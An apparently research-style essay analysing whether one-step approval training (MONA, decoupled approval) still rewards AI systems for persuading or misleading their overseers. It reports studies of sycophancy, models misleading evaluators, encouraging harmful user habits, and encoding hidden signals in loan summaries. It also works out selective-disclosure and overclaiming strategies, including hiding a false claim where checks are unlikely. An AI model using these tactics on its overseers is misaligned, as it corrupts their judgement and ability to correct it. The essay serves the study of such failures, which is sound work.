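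One way to avoid lock-in is to score each moment by the values the person would have held by then without the AI, much as a counterfactual reward function does. Carroll and colleagues point out that this gives up any improvement the AI might have helped the person make, and that Derek would still end up a poet. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead has the system pursue the person's estimated well-being, with limits on how far it may shift their preferences or beliefs. That avoids choosing one moment's values as the standard, but someone still has to measure the system's influence and decide how much is acceptable.

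### Comparison with one-step approval

One-step approval and current-reward-function optimisation remove different incentives, because the first limits which scores count towards an action and the second always uses the current reward function to produce the scores. The table assumes an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function and scores predicted outcomes itself, without relying on recorded scores.

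| Way to gain a higher score | One-step approval | Current reward function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the overseer's values to raise later scores | No longer pays | No longer pays |
| Change the overseer's values to raise this step's score | Can still pay | No longer pays, if the standard really predates the step |
| Build trust so that the overseer reads later work less critically | No longer pays | Can still pay |
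| Mislead the overseer about this step's work | Can still pay | Can still pay |
| Edit this step's recorded score | Can still pay, if the system reads the score afterwards | No longer pays |

The third row describes the trust-building report from the two-report example. An agent that adds up future scores can gain from that report even if the values behind those scores never change.

The designs also differ in how much damage a bad standard can do. If today's function contains a mistake, a current-reward-function agent can make long plans to exploit it. Everitt and colleagues say their designs do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function. A one-step agent can exploit a mistake only as far as a single approval score allows, but it also misses good plans that the overseer can't recognise.

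One-step approval can be combined with scoring by the current reward function. The agent at time k would maximise the expected value of a single term, R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ), which scores the result of its action by the standard in force before it acted. With a human overseer, a reward model fixed before the step could supply the approval. Decoupled approval could add protection if the agent can tamper with the recorded scores. Under the combined design, the agent earns nothing by building trust for later or changing the overseer's values. It still earns reward by misleading the judge about the present step, unless the score is based on accurate information from a source other than the agent's own message.

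## Why does persuasion within a single step still pay?

One-step training can still reward persuasion because an action affects what the overseer believes about it, and that belief determines the approval. For example, a manager reads an assistant's report before scoring it, so the assistant can gain by making the report look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and recommend combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge single steps.

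### A report that overclaims

Suppose the assistant in the two-report example could write its first report a third way, by presenting a guess as a finding and leaving out its doubts. The manager is impressed and gives the report an 8, but would have given it a 3 after seeing all the work behind it.

| First report | Score | Real worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 6 | 6 |
| Trust-building | 5 | 5 |
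| Overclaiming | 8 | 3 |

A one-step agent writes the overclaiming report because it scores 8 instead of 6. The manager, however, gets a report worth three points less.

A longer horizon might discourage overclaiming. Suppose the manager discovers the truth before reading the second report and gives it a 1. Overclaiming is then worth 8 + γ and the plain report is worth 6 + 6γ, so the plain report is worth more if γ is above 0.4. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 8.9 and 11.4. One-step training removes the penalty for losing real trust along with the reward for building false trust. If the manager never finds out, though, a far-sighted agent has no reason to avoid overclaiming either.

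*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a language model only for how far it shifts a reader's belief also encourages effective but misaligned shortcuts.

### A rational overseer can still be persuaded

Making the manager less gullible would help, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to persuade. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that a sender can often benefit from choosing what information to reveal, even if the receiver reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the sender is doing. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the result to a judge. The same numbers apply to an AI that submits plans to an overseer.

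Suppose 30% of the plans are sound and the rest are flawed. The overseer approves a plan if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. The AI wants every plan approved. Before looking at any plan, the AI picks a disclosure rule, which sets what it will report about sound plans and about flawed ones. The overseer knows the rule, and the AI has to follow it.

Out of 100 plans, 30 are sound and 70 are flawed. Three possible rules give these results:

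| Disclosure rule | Plans approved | Overseer's correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reveal nothing | 0 | 70 |
| Reveal everything | 30 | 100 |
| Call all 30 sound plans and 30 of the flawed ones "promising", and reveal that the other 40 are flawed | 60 | 70 |

Under the third rule, a plan labeled "promising" has a 30 in 60 chance of being sound. That just meets the overseer's standard, so the overseer approves all 60. The AI doesn't have to say anything false, because "promising" could mean that the plan passed a test that every sound plan passes and that flawed plans pass three times in seven.

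No rule can do better than 60. However the AI sorts the plans, the overseer's beliefs have to average out to 30%, because that is the true share of sound plans. If the overseer approves a share q of the plans, those plans must be at least 50% likely to be sound on average, and the rest can't be less than 0% likely. Therefore

0.3 ≥ 0.5 × q, so q ≤ 0.6.

The third rule reaches this limit, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. More generally, the highest possible approval rate is the prior probability divided by the overseer's threshold, as long as the threshold is higher than the prior. At a threshold of 75%, the AI could get 40 plans approved.

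Selective disclosure doubles the approval rate compared with full disclosure, but it doesn't help the overseer, who makes 70 correct decisions and would have made 70 by rejecting every plan unread. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a similar pattern holds in general. Under the sender's best rule, a receiver who takes the action the sender likes least is certain it is right, while one who does what the sender wants is usually only just convinced.

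Having more questions to ask doesn't help a human overseer much. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an AI that knows the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The human wants to guess correctly, and the AI wants the human to guess "yes" as often as possible. Several rules for what to reveal may be equally good for the AI. Even if it uses the one most helpful to the human, the human does at most 1.5 times as well as by guessing without the AI. If the answers are independent, the human does no better than without the AI.

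The AI's gain in the example comes from the overseer's threshold. Suppose the overseer instead gave each plan a score of 10 times its probability of being sound. The scores would average 3 under any disclosure rule, because the beliefs still average 30%, so selective disclosure would gain the AI nothing. This favours graded scores over a yes or no. But many overseers have to make a yes-or-no decision or pick the better of two replies, and in either case a small change in belief can again cause a jump in approval.

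Graded scores also leave an opening for an assistant that already knows its own result is weak. Suppose that strong reports are worth 9 and that the manager can't tell them from overclaiming ones worth 3. If one confident report in six is an overclaim, the average confident report is worth

5/6 × 9 + 1/6 × 3 = 8,

so a rational manager should give all of them an 8. The average score over all reports is accurate, but an assistant with a weak result still gets 8 by overclaiming and 6 by writing plainly. Training will then make overclaiming more common. If the manager keeps adjusting, the advantage disappears once half of all confident reports are overclaims, because their average worth is then 6. By that point the honest strong reports are getting a 6 as well.

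### Does training supply the commitment?

The 60% figure depends on the AI following its rule. Whenever the rule requires it to reveal that a plan is flawed, it would do better to call the plan promising. If it always did so, it would call all 100 plans promising, and the label would give the overseer no information. The overseer would go back to believing that each plan has a 30% chance of being sound, and would approve none of them.

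Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption with cases where something binds the sender. Prosecutors in the United States must disclose material evidence that favours the defendant, and medical researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. They also prove that a sender without such a commitment can never gain more than one who has it, so 60% is a ceiling when the overseer correctly allows for how the AI chooses its words.

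Partial commitment can be enough to reach it. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, consider a sender whose rule sometimes fails to bind. The receiver discounts the sender's messages, so they become less persuasive. In the example with 100 plans, suppose the rule binds 80% of the time and the AI otherwise calls every plan promising. On average, the AI calls 14 flawed plans promising when the rule fails to bind. It can compensate by choosing a stricter rule that gives the label to only 16 of the other 56 flawed plans, which keeps the total at 30 and the approval rate at 60%. But if the rule binds less than four sevenths of the time, more than 30 flawed plans get the label through lapses alone, and the overseer stops approving anything.

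Two recent papers suggest that training can play this binding role. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that training on human preferences shapes a model's wording into the kind of signal that Kamenica and Gentzkow describe. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) says that designers can use fine-tuning to commit a model to showing as many cues of trustworthiness as possible. The idea has some merit, since a trained model applies the same policy to every case until someone updates it.

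However, one-step training doesn't keep a model on the rule that would win it the most approvals. Suppose a model follows that rule, which wins 60. It gets approval when it labels a flawed plan "promising" and none when it admits the flaw, so training teaches it to use the label more often. If it labels even one more flawed plan "promising", the chance that a plan with that label is sound falls to 30 in 61, which is below the overseer's threshold. The loss of trust affects only later scores, so one-step training doesn't penalize the mislabelling for it.

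An overseer who tracks how often promising plans turn out to be flawed will stop approving them. Many systems instead use a fixed reward model as the judge. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that training against a frozen opponent produces a best response to that opponent. If a frozen judge approves every plan that carries the label, the best response is to put the label on all 100. The ceiling of 60% doesn't apply, because this judge doesn't adjust when the meaning of the label changes.

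Human raters probably fall in between. They can learn, but nobody tells them the model's disclosure rule, so they have to work it out from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies receivers in this position. It finds that rules designed for a receiver who already knows them work less well on one who is still learning, and it derives a minimum number of rounds the sender may need to do nearly as well as with an informed receiver. A rater who is still learning might therefore be harder to persuade than the theory predicts, or easier if they start out too trusting.

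An AI that can't invent evidence may not need commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) examines a sender who runs tests in private and chooses which results to show. The receiver can verify any result it is shown but doesn't know how many tests the sender ran. If the sender can always run at least one test and always wants approval, there is an equilibrium in which it does just as well as it would with full commitment.

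In the paper's main example, half of all products are good, and a buyer wants to be 75% sure that a product is good before adopting it. With full commitment, the seller could get two thirds of its products adopted. Now suppose the seller can run one test half the time, two tests a quarter of the time, three an eighth of the time, and so on. It uses a test that good products always pass and bad ones pass 20% of the time. It repeats the test as often as it can and shows a single pass if it gets one. A bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time, so out of 100 products, the buyer sees a pass for all 50 good ones and about 17 bad ones. A product with a pass is then exactly 75% likely to be good, and the buyer adopts it despite knowing that the seller may be hiding failures. The seller gets two thirds of its products adopted, as it would with full commitment.

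An assistant can benefit from leaving things out of a report when the manager doesn't know what it could have disclosed. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* recounts an older argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom that firms have a strong incentive to disclose the quality of their products, because rational customers will assume the worst about a firm that stays silent. In the same way, a manager who knows that an assistant has calculated a plan's cost should be alarmed if the report doesn't mention it. But if one step covers an afternoon of work, the assistant could run twenty analyses and report only the most flattering one, and the manager wouldn't know to ask about the others.

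### When the proposal does the persuading

Decoupled approval protects against an agent that tampers with its scores, because the overseer scores an independently sampled query rather than the action the agent takes. Uesato and colleagues assume that the overseer's approval of the query is accurate to begin with. But when an assistant's actions are reports, the query is also a report, and its wording can mislead the overseer.

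| Report sent | Score if the query is the plain report | Score if the query is the overclaiming report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 6 | 8 |
| Overclaiming | 6 | 8 |

In the earlier tampering example, decoupling worked because honest work scored higher than tampering in both rows. Here overclaiming scores two points higher in both rows, so it makes no difference which report the assistant sent. If the assistant overclaims 20% of the time, and a single number controls that probability as before, the average update is

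0.2 × 8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 6 × (−0.2) = +0.32.

Ordinary one-step training gives exactly the same result. If training used the reports' real worth instead of their scores, the update would be −0.48 and overclaiming would become less common.

Persuasion by the query is harder to deal with than self-aggrandizing tampering. Tampering has to happen before it can affect a score, so it gains little while it is rare. A persuasive query works even if the assistant has never sent a report like it. The average update favours overclaiming at any frequency, so decoupling does not protect the overseer even when overclaiming is rare.

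Decoupling can still cancel influence that benefits every query equally, such as a good mood left by the report the assistant sent, but the influence of the report being scored remains.

Scoring a proposal before the agent acts on it has the same weakness. In a simulated room, a proposal can be as simple as "turn left", which leaves little scope for persuasion, but a language model can describe the same plan in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. An explanation helps an overseer recognise a good plan, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to argue for a bad one.

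### Informing and misleading take the same path

The basic path criterion can't show designers which influences on the overseer are manipulative, because an honest report and a misleading one affect the score along the same path:

report → manager's belief → score

Cutting the path would remove the incentive to mislead, but the scores would no longer contain any information. If the report couldn't affect the manager's belief, and the score depended only on that belief, every report would get the same score. Suppose that score is 6. The average policy-gradient update is then

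6 × E[∇ log π] = 0,

for the same reason that a uniform bonus cancels under decoupled approval. The assistant would have no incentive to mislead the manager and no incentive to write a good report either.

MONA relies more on the overseer's judgment than ordinary reinforcement learning does, because its approval has to be based on predicted outcomes rather than real ones. Real outcomes would expose a report that overclaims, but without them the score depends on the overseer's impression.

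Clark (2026) makes the point about the shared path in *The Veto Variable*, when discussing people who can override an AI. These overseers may become less likely to intervene because the AI has earned their trust, or because it has corrupted the information they rely on. In Clark's diagram, the AI's conduct affects what the overseers observe, and what they observe affects whether they intervene. The path criterion allows an incentive to control the observation in both cases.

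Clark proposes a more specific test. Suppose someone could keep the overseers' observation truthful whatever the AI did. If the best policy would then be worth less to the AI, the AI had been benefiting from their false observation. If the policy's value stayed the same, the AI was influencing the overseers only through what it actually did.

In the reports example, the assistant's best score is 8. If the manager always saw the true quality of the work, the overclaiming report would score 3 and the best available score would be 6. By this test, the drop means the assistant has an incentive to mislead. Without the overclaiming option, the best score would be 6 either way. The test also works for selective disclosure, as long as "truthful" means that the overseer sees everything relevant. The AI that won 60 approvals without a false statement would then get only 30.

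Applying this test takes much more than a diagram, because someone has to know what the overseer would have believed with a true picture and how the scores would have changed. Clark notes that the diagram assumes a channel for manipulation and can't establish whether the AI could use that channel or would gain from using it. The two kinds of influence are also hard to separate when the AI's only action is to write something. A robot's conduct is separate from the camera image of it, so a designer could at least try to protect the camera. With a written report, the manager reads the action itself, and the honest and misleading versions differ only in the assistant's choice of words.

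### Is manipulation within one step easier to detect?

Farquhar and colleagues' main reply is that single-step reward hacking is often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step reward hacking. They argue that there are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, that early steps can make the evaluation of later ones less reliable, and that a long sequence can lead to situations no human has seen before.

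Detection doesn't have to be perfect to remove the incentive. Suppose the manager catches an overclaiming report with probability d and then gives it the 3 it deserves. Its expected score is

8 × (1 − d) + 3 × d = 8 − 5d,

which is less than the plain report's 6 if d is above 40%. A manager who catches half of all overclaims therefore makes overclaiming a bad bet, and one-step training will discourage it.

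That calculation treats all overclaims as equally easy to catch. Suppose instead there are three kinds, each scoring 8 if the manager misses it and 3 otherwise.

| Kind of overclaim | Chance of detection | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cites a source that doesn't exist | 80% | 4 |
| Leaves out an important caveat | 50% | 5.5 |
| Chooses a flattering comparison | 10% | 7.5 |

Deterrence depends on how well the overseer detects the most rewarding overclaim the model can find, rather than on the average detection rate. The average across the three is about 47%, above the 40% that seemed to be enough, but training discourages the first two and reinforces the third. Similarly, an agent in REALab learned to evade the detector when it was penalized for tampering. A model that explores more widely is likely to find more rewarding overclaims.

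Longer steps make detection harder. Suppose a report contains one false claim and the manager has time to check four claims chosen at random. In a report with five claims, the manager finds the false one 80% of the time. With ten claims the chance is 40%, the break-even point, and with forty it is 10%. The assistant may also influence which claims the manager checks, for example by putting the false one in a dull paragraph about methods.

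Farquhar and colleagues expect one long step to be easier to evaluate than several shorter steps of the same total length, because an agent taking several steps can change course after each response from its environment. But they add that very long or consequential single steps are also very hard to evaluate. They advise keeping steps safely smaller than an agent would need to do unacceptable harm at once. They say this could be a severe constraint for a strongly superhuman system, and nobody knows how short the steps would have to be.

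An overseer who scores one click at a time can see where each click led before scoring the next, so a mistaken approval may soon come to light and the agent can go back. However, a short message isn't always easy to check. "I tested this and found no problems" is one sentence, but verifying it could take a day. Splitting a report into sentences means each score covers fewer claims, but it doesn't make any of them easier to verify.

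A higher detection rate can also be misleading, because an overseer can catch more flawed work either by getting better at telling it from sound work or just by rejecting work more readily. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that act as overseers, separates these two effects. The paper hypothesizes that a more detailed record of how the work was done gives the overseer more to verify and leads it to reject more sound work.

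Suspicion reduces the incentive to overclaim, but it also discourages honest confidence. If the manager takes three points off every confident report, an overclaiming report falls from 8 to 5 and no longer beats the plain one. A strong, honest report loses the same three points, so the assistant learns to write plainly even when it has something important to say.

The argument from detection is weaker still if the AI knows much more than its overseer, and in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model this holds even if the overseer makes no mistakes. Suppose an AI can sort the 100 plans only roughly, into 40 that are each 60% likely to be sound and 60 that are each 10% likely. If it discloses this, the overseer approves the 40 better plans. If it mixes ten of the worse plans in with them, it can get all 50 approved, because on average 25 of the 50 are sound. An AI that can identify every sound plan gets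 30 approved through full disclosure and 60 through selective disclosure. This better-informed AI could be far more useful to the overseer, but it gains 30 approvals by holding information back, while the less-informed AI gains 10.

A larger gap in knowledge also makes it harder for a real overseer to recognise misleading claims. Clark warns that the test for manipulation stops working once overseers can't evaluate the AI's conduct, because they then can't give informed trust even to an AI that is being honest. Such an overseer could still shorten the steps, but might not know which were short enough to judge.

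## Do models trained on single responses learn to persuade their raters?

Models trained on single responses sometimes learn to persuade their raters. Developers commonly train chatbots on ratings of single replies, which is close to one-step training, so these chatbots are a practical test of whether persuasion within a step is rewarded. Such training can reward a model for agreeing with people who are wrong. There is less evidence that it teaches models to make wrong answers more convincing, and the set-up of the main study on this is disputed.

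### One reply, one score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a chatbot trains on scores from a reward model that predicts which replies people prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the chatbot gets a customer's prompt, writes a reply and receives a score, and the episode ends. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) still analyse RLHF in this single-reply form in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

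The training has no later conversation to reward. A prompt may include earlier messages, but they get no credit for the next reply's score.

But the model can still plan ahead within a reply. A chatbot writes one word or part of a word at a time, and a single score reinforces all of those choices. It could learn to admit a small weakness in the first paragraph because that makes the claim in the fourth more believable. This all happens within one step, and a longer reply leaves more room for it.

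### Raters who prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answers. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

The researchers tested whether ratings encouraged this by examining 15,000 pairs of replies in which people had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted the human choices from those labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. Being more truthful also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

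"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also compared replies that endorsed each of 266 common misconceptions with replies that corrected it. The reward model used for Claude 2 preferred the endorsement to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

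These endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The crowd-workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so the endorsements probably convinced some workers rather than flattering them.

During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, two kinds of sycophancy increased. The model more often praised work because the user liked it, and more often repeated a user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, sycophancy fell on two of their three measures.

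### How training amplifies a bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why the same kind of training can push in either direction. RLHF usually rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

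Suppose every reply that agrees with a user's false belief scores Δ points more than every reply that corrects it. Then

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(βΔ).

If the model originally agrees 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.25. With βΔ = 1, they rise to about 0.68, so the model agrees 40% of the time. With βΔ = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If corrections score higher instead, so that βΔ = −1, agreement falls to 8%.

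Real scores vary within each group, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can push the model towards agreement. If a model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has few agreeing replies to reinforce.

The researchers measured this bias in publicly available reward models. For each prompt that contained a false belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. An average across all prompts could show sycophancy falling even though it was rising on about a third of them.

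### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Agreeing with a rater's existing belief is different from changing the rater's mind. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model leads people to accept its wrong answers. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Each response received one reward, so the training was one-step.

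The researchers tried two reward models for the story questions, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on people's judgements of similar answers. For programming, they based the reward on whether the program passed two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, giving them three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. These evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced an answer.

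| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

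After training, the story model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and some of its faulty programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those from before training (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness doesn't explain their extra mistakes.

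### A challenge to the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the story task. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward models didn't see the stories at all.

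A little algebra shows why this matters. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the chance that the judge approves a right answer, and b the chance that it approves a wrong one. Then

approval = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

A judge that can't see the story can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, so a and b are nearly equal and greater accuracy barely raises approval. If the model can't see the story either, it has little chance of becoming more accurate, and the only way left to gain approval is to make its answers sound better.

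Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near chance (50%) in the original experiment.

Persuasion can still raise approval after these repairs, but by less. Suppose the judge approves 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Raising accuracy from 49% to 72% then adds about 9 points of approval. Getting the judge to approve 60% of wrong answers rather than 50% adds 5.1 points at 49% accuracy, but only 2.8 at 72%.

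The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups, and the researchers didn't repeat the human evaluation. When they hid most of the story again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or its reasoning accounts for part of the difference. They also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't rerun that task.

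Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long source, and that truncation is common in popular training software. The first point has some merit, since persuasion within a step matters most when the judge can't check the work. But it also means the story results are evidence about poorly informed judges, not about RLHF in general. In a separate control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused much of the effect.

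### Feedback from users

Paid raters usually judge replies to other people's questions, but companies can also train on ratings from the users themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users in four situations, only two of which count as one-step training.

| Situation | Scored turns | What the model learned |
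| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style conversations | 1 | To encourage harmful habits |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree with extreme views |
| Help with bookings | 2 | To lie about failed bookings or steer users away from booking |
| Advice about risky choices | 2 | To nudge users towards harmful actions |

In the two-turn situations, the training added up feedback from the whole conversation. A one-step model might also learn to lie about a booking, because the lie pleases the user immediately, but this experiment can't confirm that.

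In the one-turn experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already had safety training, learned within a few rounds to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. In another version of the therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded such replies. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard sycophancy tests barely detected the change.

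The simulated users were language models, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful encouragement. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find such people if they exist, but not how common they are. It is also mostly evidence that models learn to please users rather than persuade them, since the users in the therapy conversations already wanted to do the harmful thing.

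### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users complained that it had become too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had introduced a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

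OpenAI believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, which quotes the second statement. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some human testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but that OpenAI launched it after good results in trials with users.

The episode involved real people, and it fits the theory that one-step approval rewards flattery, because a thumbs-up usually rates one reply. But OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and thinks each change may have contributed, so we can't tell from the episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could penalise flattery that users later regret, but it could also reward a model for building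 up their trust.

### Newer evidence

Earlier studies often counted agreement as sycophancy without checking whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only agreement that is inappropriate in context. They calculated how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one in three sets of human preferences.

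| Preference data | Margin in favour of agreement, all claims | Margin on invalid moral claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (crowd-workers) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, which weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is large. The results suggest that developers can reduce the problem by changing who rates replies and what they ask raters to judge.

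Many developers now use language models as raters. The same researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with AI judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the judges emphasised these values than when they played them down. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

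Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points across 14 models when a profile of the user was added just before the question, without any further training. Some of the flattery users see may therefore depend more on the information a chatbot has about them than on its latest round of ratings.

To study persuasive wording, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length, because reward models often favour long replies. The model's replies got shorter but more confident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy didn't change. Ordinary training on single replies therefore didn't make this model overconfident, but removing one way to score well with the reward model led it to another. The researchers also reviewed 30 published attempts to fix biases in preference training, and none provided enough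 evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating a new one.

Since 2023, researchers have learned to separate flattery from justified agreement, and in at least one large set of human preferences, raters hardly favoured agreement at all. But none of these studies ran the same test on successive generations of models, so it is hard to tell how much the models themselves have improved.

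### Could something else explain the results?

Models may flatter people because they have learned to imitate human writing. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Ratings may also contribute. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, earlier training sets the original odds of agreement, and the reward multiplies them. Imitation alone can't explain why the model in the therapy experiment began to encourage theft only after training on user feedback.

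Raters make mistakes even when a model hasn't been trained to exploit them. Wen's evaluators accepted 30% to 47% of wrong answers before RLHF. The evidence of learned persuasion is the increase from that baseline. A study that measures only how often people accept a trained model's errors can't distinguish learned persuasion from ordinary rater error.

A third possibility is that models exploit quirks of the reward model that would not sway a person, which is a problem but isn't persuasion of the human rater. Such quirks may explain some of the 95% preference for endorsing misconceptions over bare corrections, because Sharma's team didn't ask people to make that comparison. Quirks can't fully explain Wen's results, because human approval rose too, or the GPT-4o update, which did well with users.

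### The missing comparison

Evidence that one-step training rewards persuasion doesn't show whether a longer horizon would increase or reduce it. To find out, researchers would need conversations with several replies, each scored separately. Using the same prompts and raters, they could train one copy of a model on each reply's own score (γ = 0) and another on that score plus discounted later scores (γ = 0.9, for example). A third copy, trained on whether its replies are actually correct, would help separate learned persuasion from ordinary rater error.

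New raters would then judge all three copies' replies to questions with known answers. If persuasion comes mainly from each reply's own score, raters should accept more wrong answers from both approval-trained copies than from the copy not trained on approval. If the longer horizon also teaches a model to build trust, raters should become less critical as a conversation with the γ = 0.9 copy goes on. The longer horizon could instead reduce persuasion if raters discover mistakes later, as with the overclaiming report.

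There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. The MONA experiments by Farquhar and colleagues tested for reward hacks that need several steps, not for persuasion. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to unstable training, so their result doesn't show that the horizon makes no difference.

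## How can incentives that reach past the step return?

One-step training doesn't use later scores, but later events can affect training in other ways. The overseer might wait for the outcome before scoring an action. Developers might keep whichever trained model does best in the long run, or train a new model on data that an older one produced. A model may also pick up long-term aims from something other than its approval scores.

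### Approval that waits for the outcome

Suppose the manager in the two-report example waits for the second report before scoring the first, then gives the first report the total for both. The plain report gets 6 + 6 = 12, and the trust-building report gets 5 + 9 = 14. Training now teaches the assistant to build trust, even with a discount factor of zero, because the 14 is the first report's own score. MONA's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the approval depends on a later state.

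A more sensible-looking method can have the same effect. In their loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each of the agent's summaries to a frozen model, which accepted or rejected the application, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent can't coordinate with its future self, because the frozen model makes the decision and never learns.

The agent soon learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the decisions changed too. In their data, the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The difference in tone could be subtle. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when the application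 said she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it said she was English.

In a hypothetical example, a neutral summary leads the frozen model to the right decision 70% of the time and earns 0.4 on average under the task's scoring. A slanted summary that raises the share of right decisions to 90% earns 0.8, so one-step training reinforces the slant. Each figure is the score for a single action, so shortening the horizon makes no difference.

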